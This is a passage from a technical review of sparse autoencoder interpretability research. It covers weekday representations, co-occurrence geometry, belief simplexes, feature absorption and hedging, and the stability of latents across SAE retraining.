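### A ring or seven points

A single quantity that varies continuously around the week should have meaningful values between Monday and Tuesday. In their plots, Engels and colleagues saw the days at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and found that late times moved the activation towards the next day and early times moved it towards the previous one.

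Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, reporting mainly on Llama. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days at layer 2, then moved an activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. A small disturbance at layer 2 also had the least effect on layer 28 when the activation was near one of the seven days. Part of this pattern could come from the model having only seven day names to output. When they removed those names from the output probabilities, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear.

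The model represented the time of day mostly outside the plane of the days, which contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours across 22 clock times. The time shifted activations within the plane by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as those caused by the time. Moving an activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it equally far along the off-ring part of the difference between late and early times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

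Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. The activations formed seven clusters with mostly empty space between them, so the gaps in the earlier plots were not caused by artificial prompts. Mistral's SAE clusters contain some intermediate values, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. These are additional words with their own positions, so the clusters could still be larger sets of discrete points.

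Engels and colleagues' indices cannot settle whether the weekday cluster is one multi-dimensional feature. Seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon have an S of about 2 bits and an M of 0.29, close to the values for a continuous circle. Under the strict definition, however, the seven points are a mixture, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution. The interventions still show that the arrangement of the days matters for arithmetic. The cluster is therefore better described as seven states arranged in a shared plane than as one continuous quantity.

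### Circles from word statistics

PCA might produce a ring without the network having learned anything specific about weeks. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show when this happens. They start from a standard measure of how much more often two words appear near each other than their separate frequencies would predict:

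log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Suppose that for months or days this value depends only on how far apart the two words are in the calendar. The matrix of these values then looks the same from every starting point in the cycle, and the principal components of the resulting word vectors are sine and cosine waves. When neighbouring words are the most similar, plotting the first sine against the first cosine arranges the words in a circle in calendar order.

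For example, suppose two days of the week have a similarity of 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.2 if two apart and 0.1 if three apart, and each day has a similarity of 1 with itself. After centring, the days form a regular heptagon in the first two principal components, which account for 62 per cent of the variance. If every pair of days were equally similar, no plane would stand out. PCA therefore needs some structure in the similarities to produce a ring, but a simple table of seven words can provide it.

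Karkada and colleagues found the same circles in Wikipedia word embeddings, which are trained only on such pairs of words and do no arithmetic. The formula divides by each word's frequency, so the circle does not arise merely because some names are more common. The circle remained when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also vary with the season.

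A ring in a language model can thus originate in the text and still be part of the network. Only interventions can provide evidence that the network computes with it. The theory also covers sequences with ends, such as the years of a century. Their components are also waves and form a curve when plotted, so GPT-2's ring of years is weak evidence for a cyclic feature.

### Triangles as beliefs

Some multi-dimensional features might represent uncertainty instead of position in a cycle. If a model tracks which of three hidden states produced a text, it assigns them probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each set of probabilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates, which measure how much each corner contributes. With more states, the shape is a simplex, which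 generalizes the triangle to higher dimensions. Earlier work had found simplexes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in Gemma-2-9B, using an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20. He grouped the decoder directions by k-subspace clustering:

1. Choose a number of starting subspaces that are well spread out.
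2. Assign each decoder direction to the subspace that contains most of it.
3. Refit each subspace to the directions assigned to it, and repeat.

K-subspace clustering resembles k-means, but each group has a plane or larger subspace in place of a centre. Two latents on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine similarity of −1, so a method that groups similar directions can link them only through the latents in between. K-subspace clustering can group them directly because they lie in the same plane.

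Levinson divided the latents into 512 clusters and, separately, into 768. For each cluster with at least three dimensions, he reconstructed the cluster's contribution to each activation and fitted an AANet, an autoencoder that expresses each point as a blend of a few extreme points, or corners. He looked for a number of corners beyond which the fit improved little, and required at least three because two would give only a line. Thirteen clusters qualified, eleven with three corners and two with four.

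As a control, he randomly divided the latents into sets of the same sizes as the original groups and applied the same screening. Three random sets passed, compared with 13 original groups. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, a split at least this uneven in favour of the original groups would occur about 1 per cent of the time. But k-subspace clustering selects groups that fit into few dimensions, so its groups should pass a test for low-dimensional shapes more often than random sets, whether or not they represent beliefs.

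Separate latents can also each cover part of a region so that their activations together form a triangle, which Levinson calls a tiling artefact. He argues that in that case, the best single latent should predict the model's next token as well as the barycentric coordinates do. For each of the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, he compared the two predictors on points near the corners and on points inside the simplex.

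| Clusters | Passed near the corners | Passed inside | Passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 real | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The caption of Levinson's results table credits one random cluster with passing inside, but its entries and his text show none.)

Five of the thirteen real clusters passed and none of the three random ones did, but this difference could be due to chance. If passing were unrelated to whether a cluster was real, all three random clusters would still fail in 29 per cent of cases where five of the sixteen passed. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, treat the 50 tokens as independent, though they come from the same passages. Two of the random clusters were also much larger than any real one, with 51 and 47 latents compared with 4 to 26.

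The test also compares barycentric coordinates for a triangle, which contain two free numbers, with a single latent, which provides only one. If one latent tracked grammatical person and another tracked formality, a summary of both could predict better than either alone, even if the model did not represent a probability distribution over three states. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer. The five successes therefore show that the groups contain information spread over several latents, but not that this information is a probability distribution.

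Levinson also tried to steer the model towards each corner. Eight of the thirteen clusters had corners that could be described reliably enough to test, and a language model judged whether the generated text matched each corner's description. These clusters scored between 0.118 and 0.419, which overlaps with the random clusters' range of 0.150 to 0.358. A cluster of six latents related to first, second and third person scored highest. It was also the only cluster to do well in both steering and prediction, but the other four clusters that passed the prediction test had not qualified for steering.

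The person cluster may not represent a mixture. Near each corner, a single latent accounts for at least 97 per cent of the group's activation. Inside the triangle, where a blend should matter most, the barycentric coordinates predict worse than the best latent. Three related features that are rarely active together would produce a similar pattern, and Engels and colleagues would count such a group as reducible.

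Levinson chose the clusters by their geometry, then tested them with prediction and steering instead of relying on a PCA plot. Token frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because several clusters seem to separate function words from content words. A position in the simplex may therefore mostly reflect which kind of word the model has just read. Levinson accepts that correlated surface features could explain the shapes. On artificial data with five known hidden processes, his method found a separate cluster for each, though the clusters predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of only 0.61.

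### Three ways to cover a curve

Levinson treats tiling as something to exclude, whereas Bhalla and colleagues regard it as the way SAEs normally represent a curved set of activations, or manifold. They distinguish three arrangements, which the days of the week can illustrate:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents is active for every day, and their relative strengths give the position.
- **Shattering:** each latent is active for one day only.
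- **Dilution:** several latents are active for each day, and the sets for different days overlap.

Capture is the most compact arrangement, but it is hard to achieve when latents cannot be negative. Two such latents with perpendicular directions cover only a quarter of a plane, and covering the whole plane takes at least three. In one of Engels and colleagues' artificial tests, an SAE with two latents solved this by using its constant b to shift the circle into that quarter. A full-sized SAE adds the same constant to every token, so it cannot shift each circle separately.

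Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if a group of k decoder directions spans the manifold's subspace and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for k = 2. Dictionaries with near-duplicate latents, such as some of the Gemma Scope SAEs described earlier, violate this condition. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with a step-by-step search, so it does not guarantee that a trained encoder would find the right latents.

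Using more latents for one feature can lower an SAE's training loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* illustrates this with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. If exactly one latent is active at each point, 4 evenly spaced latents reproduce 82 per cent of the variance, 8 reproduce 95 per cent and 24 reproduce 99.4 per cent. Going from 8 to 24 latents adds little, and the paper suggests that an SAE may learn these extra latents at the expense of rarer features.

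Bhalla and colleagues first tested which arrangement SAEs learn on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present in each sample. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when k was close to 4. With smaller k, unrelated groups of latents each covered part of a shape, and with larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point.

They then tested concepts such as temperature, age, colour and day in five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. As they added latents one at a time, the share of a concept's variance that the latents reproduced kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the concept's number of dimensions, then levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly use dilution. Among the latents for years, for example, some responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others indicated the decade.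 This explains why one latent can be hard to interpret even when the group has a clear meaning, and it partly motivated the block-sparse models built to represent such groups directly.

### Recovering the groups

The arrangements call for different clustering methods. Latents that capture a manifold fire together but may have perpendicular directions, so cosine similarity can miss them. Latents that shatter it never fire together, so Jaccard similarity will miss them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of their couplings Jᵢⱼ in an Ising model, whether positive or negative:

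1. Record which latents are active on each token, and fit the Ising model with a penalty that keeps the number of links small.
2. Take the absolute value of each coupling, and find densely linked groups with the Louvain algorithm.
3. Apply PCA to each group's activations, and keep the group if a few components account for most of the variance.

The signs of the couplings show which arrangement a group of latents has. Seven latents that each respond to a different day would have negative couplings in all 21 pairs. A group that captures the days would have only positive couplings, and dilution gives a mix of both. Dilution is the hardest arrangement to recover because its couplings do not form clear groups, so the last step is needed.

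The Ising model accounts for how often each latent fires, so it handles token frequency better than raw counts do. Bhalla and colleagues also intend it to separate latents that share a manifold from latents whose concepts only occur together in text. This works only when other latents in the model explain the association. Latents for legal citations and court names would still have a positive coupling if no other latent explained why they appear together. The PCA check in step 3 would not necessarily reject them, because two related features also occupy few dimensions.

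Another weakness is that Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts they expected to vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else changed, so PCA could show little besides the intended variation. Of the groups they report recovering, only the one for measurement error represents a concept they had not chosen in advance. That group is better evidence that the method can discover structure, but it is a single example, and they give no count of how many other groups made no sense.

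Bhalla and colleagues also steered Llama along several of the curves at layer 19 and found that its predictions changed smoothly, for instance from one day to the next. This is evidence that the curves matter to the model, though smoothness can depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues found that the output moved in steps at layer 2 and changed more gradually at layer 28. Bhalla and colleagues steered using averages of the model's activations, so their experiment tests the curves and not the groups of latents that the Ising model recovered.

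Comparing SAEs helps separate the network's structure from the SAE's. The decoder directions of different SAEs matched poorly, but within a single manifold, points that were close together in one SAE's latents tended to be close together in another's. This suggests that the manifold's shape comes from the network and its division into latents comes from the SAE. The similarity is partly due to good reconstruction, because the SAEs in the main analysis all explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the same activations, which would have been hard without preserving at least some of the large shapes in them.

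## How correlated features distort the latents that are clustered

Jaccard graphs, HDBSCAN and Ising models all start from latents that an SAE has already learned. Features that often occur together in the training text affect which latents the SAE learns and when those latents fire. As a result, some real relations disappear from the counts, and some groups appear that don't exist in the network. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers choose the true features and can compare the latents with them.

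### Why "starts with S" fails to fire on "short"

One SAE latent for Gemma-2-2B fires on words beginning with S. It detects them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and show that training for sparsity encourages it.

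Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", with both perpendicular and of length one. The token "short" then has the activation g + s. Two dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly:

| Decoder directions | Latents active on "short" | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|
| g and s | 2 | 2 |
| g and (g + s)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower L0 and the lower L1 penalty. It requires the general latent to be off whenever the specific one is on, which the encoder can achieve by subtracting s from the general latent's input.

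Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls all the way along the path between the two. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), let p be the share of tokens with both features, and let q be the share with the general one alone. The expected sum of the latents is

p(2 − δ) + q

In their proof, the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer as it absorbs the general feature. If every direction must have length one, as is usual, the sum becomes p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + q. This sum also falls steadily as δ increases, but full absorption saves only 0.59p instead of p.

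Trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. In a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE learned one latent per feature when the features were independent. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features perfectly.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent still fired on shared tokens, but at 0.22 instead of 1. In another test, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A cutoff like the one Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2 could make partial absorption look like full absorption in a co-occurrence count.

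### How common absorption is

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for words beginning with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this latent off reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the absorbed direction caused it.

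"A is for Absorption" measures absorption across many SAEs by finding tokens where the probe identified the first letter correctly but every latent for that letter was inactive. It counts a token as absorbed if one other latent had a direction slightly similar to the probe's and a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe got right.

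"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates absorption, because it misses general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always begins with S. Many general and specific concepts are related more loosely, and the toy results suggest that absorption would be weaker for them.

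Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which several latents divide up a general feature without leaving gaps. For example, one Gemma SAE splits the feature for words beginning with the letter L into one latent for "l" and another for "L". A token has only one first letter, so the two should almost never fire together, and a Jaccard graph would not link them.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something different, where the specific features lose their own latents and one shared direction represents the whole family. Suppose that k specific features are active at once, each adding a part of size α that the shared direction misses, and that each active latent costs λ. Using only the shared latent costs λ + kα², and using all the specific ones costs kλ. The shared latent is cheaper when

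λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active features and about 0.31 for five. The formula predicted the change to within 15 per cent in all 30 synthetic settings. In this case, a single latent would replace the features that occur together most, leaving no group for clustering to find.

### A relation that disappears from the graph

Pair (c) in the first section consisted of a general latent that fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and a specific one that fires on 50 of those 1,000. The table shows what absorption does to the pair. (The calculation is not Chanin and colleagues' own.)

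| Shared tokens absorbed | General fires on | Both fire on | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 30 of 50 | 970 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| All 50 | 950 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | −0.02 |

Full absorption makes a specific latent and a more common, general one look unrelated even when their relation is as strong as possible. Conditional probabilities no longer help either, because the probability that the general latent fires when the specific one does has dropped from 1 to 0. This is probably why "one" and "May" are missing from the clusters for numbers and months.

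Decoder directions change in the opposite way. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, absorption raises the cosine similarity between their latents from 0 to 0.71. Latents for horses and cows that have both absorbed "animal" have a similarity of 0.5 with each other, so they could form a decoder cluster even though the network represents horses and cows along perpendicular directions. The animal feature they share is real, but the SAE put it in both latents. The effect can also be too weak to notice, as the similarity of 0.12 for "short" suggests.

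Two latents with similar directions that never fire together might be a case of absorption, or they might represent alternatives like Monday and Tuesday, where neither is a special case of the other. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder weights differ, since absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. They note that such differences could have other causes.

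### Narrow SAEs mix correlated features

Absorption can happen even when there is a latent for every feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of correlated features into the same latent. The paper traces this to the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty, and finds that it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

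A simple case shows why. Suppose a latent fires exactly when feature f is present, and a second feature h has no latent of its own. If the latent's activation is always 1, the decoder vector with the lowest reconstruction error is

f + [P(h | f) − P(h | no f)] h

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent contains only its own feature. Suppose instead that h is the feature for court names, present on 65 per cent of tokens with legal citations and 5 per cent of other tokens. The citation latent then contains 0.6 times the court feature. If a latent for judges contains the same amount, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.26, even though the citation and judge features are perpendicular. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the typical similarity between random directions is only about 0.04.

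Mixing can also create false co-occurrence, as it does in tied SAEs, which use the same directions for encoding and decoding. With four features and four latents, a tied SAE avoids absorption because its encoder and decoder cannot differ. But suppose it has five latents for 20 features, and one feature without its own latent is present whenever feature A or B is. The latents for A and B each include part of this extra feature, so they fire weakly when it appears alone and can fire together on tokens that contain neither A nor B. Their decoder directions remain perpendicular because each latent also includes a small negative amount of the other's feature. A co-occurrence graph could therefore link the two latents even though clustering by direction would not group them.

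Too many latents cause different problems. An ordinary SAE with eight latents for four independent features learned two copies of one latent, which would probably form a meaningless cluster. It also learned a latent for a combination of two features, which fired instead of their individual latents whenever both features were present. This hides the tokens on which the two features occur together.

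It is less clear how much correlation matters at a realistic scale. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. Changing the strength of random correlations between features affected the SAEs less than changing the amount of superposition did. The paper suggests that superposition and hierarchy overshadowed the effect, and hierarchy is itself an extreme form of correlation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features were independent, yet three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. Removing correlations therefore does not ensure that an SAE finds the right latents.

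How well a latent matches a feature also depends on the test. Chanin scores SAEs on this benchmark by comparing decoder directions with the true ones, and separately by comparing when latents and features are active. In the four-feature toy model, the general latent has exactly the right direction but is inactive in a fifth of the cases where its feature is active, so its F1 score is 0.89. A test of directions alone would not detect the absorption that distorts the co-occurrence count.

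### How much co-occurrence recovery can tolerate

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a condition under which the true features can be recovered. They assume that each activation vector is a nonnegative sum of a few of n features with nearly perpendicular directions. Let nᵢ be the number of vectors that contain feature i and nᵢⱼ the number that contain both i and j. Their measure of co-occurrence is

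ρ₂ = max nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

where the maximum is over all pairs. It is the largest probability that one feature is present given that another is, which is also the largest overlap coefficient of any pair. Their theorem requires ρ₂ to be well below 1/√n.

A rough calculation (not Chen and colleagues' own) shows where this threshold comes from. The average of all the activation vectors that contain feature i is feature i's direction plus every other feature's direction multiplied by at most about ρ₂. Since the directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared lengths of the other features' contributions add up, so their combined length is at most about ρ₂√n. Feature i stands out clearly only if this length is well below 1. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every other feature co-occurs with i as often as possible, so recovery may still succeed above the threshold.

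Chen and colleagues tested the condition on 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features in each vector. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents using their own algorithm, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256, or 0.0625. The latents separated clearly into those that matched a feature and those that did not, but only when ρ₂ was below that value.

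Language cannot meet this condition, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover text. For 16,384 features, ρ₂ would have to be well below 0.008, but a single pair such as "animal" and "horse" raises it to 1. We cannot tell from the theorem how many latents will be wrong, because ρ₂ depends on the worst pair, and one bad pair need not damage every latent. In the toy model of absorption, for example, the two features outside the hierarchy were recovered perfectly.

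### Whether clusters survive retraining

Another way to test latents is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common criterion, which counts a latent as reproduced if its decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7 with some decoder direction in the second SAE.

Stability depends heavily on k, the number of active latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of latents were stable for k = 64 and 56 per cent for k = 128, but almost none for k = 256. The crowding of a latent's neighbourhood predicted its stability with an AUROC of at least 0.81. Latents in decoder clusters have close neighbours by definition, so their stability may differ from the average.

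A cluster can reappear across training runs even when its individual latents do not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable latents often belong to low-dimensional subspaces that reappear in other runs. In their synthetic model, SAEs recovered the subspace of a multi-dimensional feature but divided it into different latents each time. For example, four perpendicular directions can be replaced by four others in the same space, each with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 or −0.5 with each original. No latent would count as reproduced, even though the space would be identical. This supports clusters that describe a shared subspace, such as the plane for days of the week, more than Jaccard clusters, whose meaning depends on when each latent fires.

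Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, replace the yes-or-no criterion with a fraction. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation. They then move the weights of one SAE onto those of the other in the way that minimizes the total mismatch, which is lower for latents that are active on the same tokens. An added penalty spreads the weight more evenly. The fraction of a latent's weight that moves to another latent measures how well the two correspond.

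This handles splitting and absorption better than one-to-one matching. If a latent splits into two parts with 70 and 30 per cent of its squared activation, its weight moves to them in those proportions. Their activation similarities to the original are 0.84 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the smaller part. For pair (c) under full absorption, 5 per cent of the general latent's weight would move to the specific latent, assuming equal activations. These figures come from idealised models that include only the latents involved, whereas in a full SAE every latent competes for the same weight.

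Two SAEs, trained with different seeds on a small model of children's stories, each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". About 99 per cent of the first latent's weight moved to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second's weight. Whether the two latents count as the same feature therefore depends on which one the comparison starts from.

Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs trained with different seeds for GPT-2 Small and two other models. The weakest latents, which had 10 per cent of the total squared activation, caused 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds, while the strongest, which had 50 per cent, caused 16 to 29 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. But a Jaccard graph ignores how strongly a latent activates once it passes the threshold, so many of the graph's clusters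 could consist of latents that would not reappear with another seed.

The same method can measure how much of one group's weight moves to another, so it could directly test whether a cluster persists. Suvorikova and colleagues apply it to individual latents and to groups ranked by strength, but not to clusters found by co-occurrence or direction. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of latents were highly stable across runs.

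### General latents that return in larger SAEs

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about individual latents in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's representations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Their main theorem allows far more co-occurrence than Chen and colleagues' condition. For any two features, each must be absent from at least some minimum share of the inputs that contain the other. A second theorem covers hierarchies of features. However, they assume that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary with the right number of active latents.

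They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings from two models. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, at the same threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For PCA, the figure was at most 15 per cent.

The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return once the SAE is large enough. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with four different openings.

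| Number of latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general feature. But the larger SAE also had more active latents (k = 128 instead of 32). When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones, the dip disappeared, so having too few active latents may explain the splitting better than having too small a dictionary.

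They use the same idea to explain clusters of decoder directions, which they expect to weaken once an SAE can represent the shared general feature separately. Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. But k again doubled between the two SAEs, and these latents are for spelling in an embedding model, so the result may not apply to clusters such as Team Steer's cooking latents. The idea also cannot explain the weekday plane as an artifact of the SAE, because that plane appears in the network's own activations and changing it affects the model's answers.

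### Remedies and their costs

Some newer SAEs build hierarchies into their design. The one in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each top-level latent its own set of 16 or 64 sublatents. Its loss also penalises the reconstruction error from the top level alone, so that the general latents must be useful by themselves. On Gemma 2-2B, it reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE at every size tested. However, it is less flexible, since the researcher has to choose the number of sublatents and the weight of an additional penalty.

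Cao, Nhat and colleagues (*Tree SAE*, 2026) point out that earlier methods identify hierarchies by checking that a specific latent fires only when the general one does. This check fails for an absorbed pair, because the general latent is off when the specific one fires. Their SAE adds a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. It learned more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs and performed about as well on several standard benchmarks.

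A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so its first latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages general latents, but hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries like the smallest of these. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose a modified version to reduce hedging. Removing absorption may also not be enough to make counts reliable, since Bolik and colleagues found that latents dropped out of noun phrases about as often in SAEs designed to avoid absorption as in other SAEs.

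Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that larger ordinary SAEs reduce the need for such designs. In their largest SAE for one model, they found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Using larger SAEs requires more computation and the right k. A higher k restored their general latents, but in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, almost no latents were stable at the highest k. The two studies used different SAEs and networks, so neither gives a value of k that would work everywhere.

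In a hierarchical SAE, a sublatent can fire only when its parent does, so the two co-occur by design. Block-sparse featurizers have a similar drawback for clustering. The arrangement of sublatents under parents is better evidence if it reappears when the SAE is retrained.
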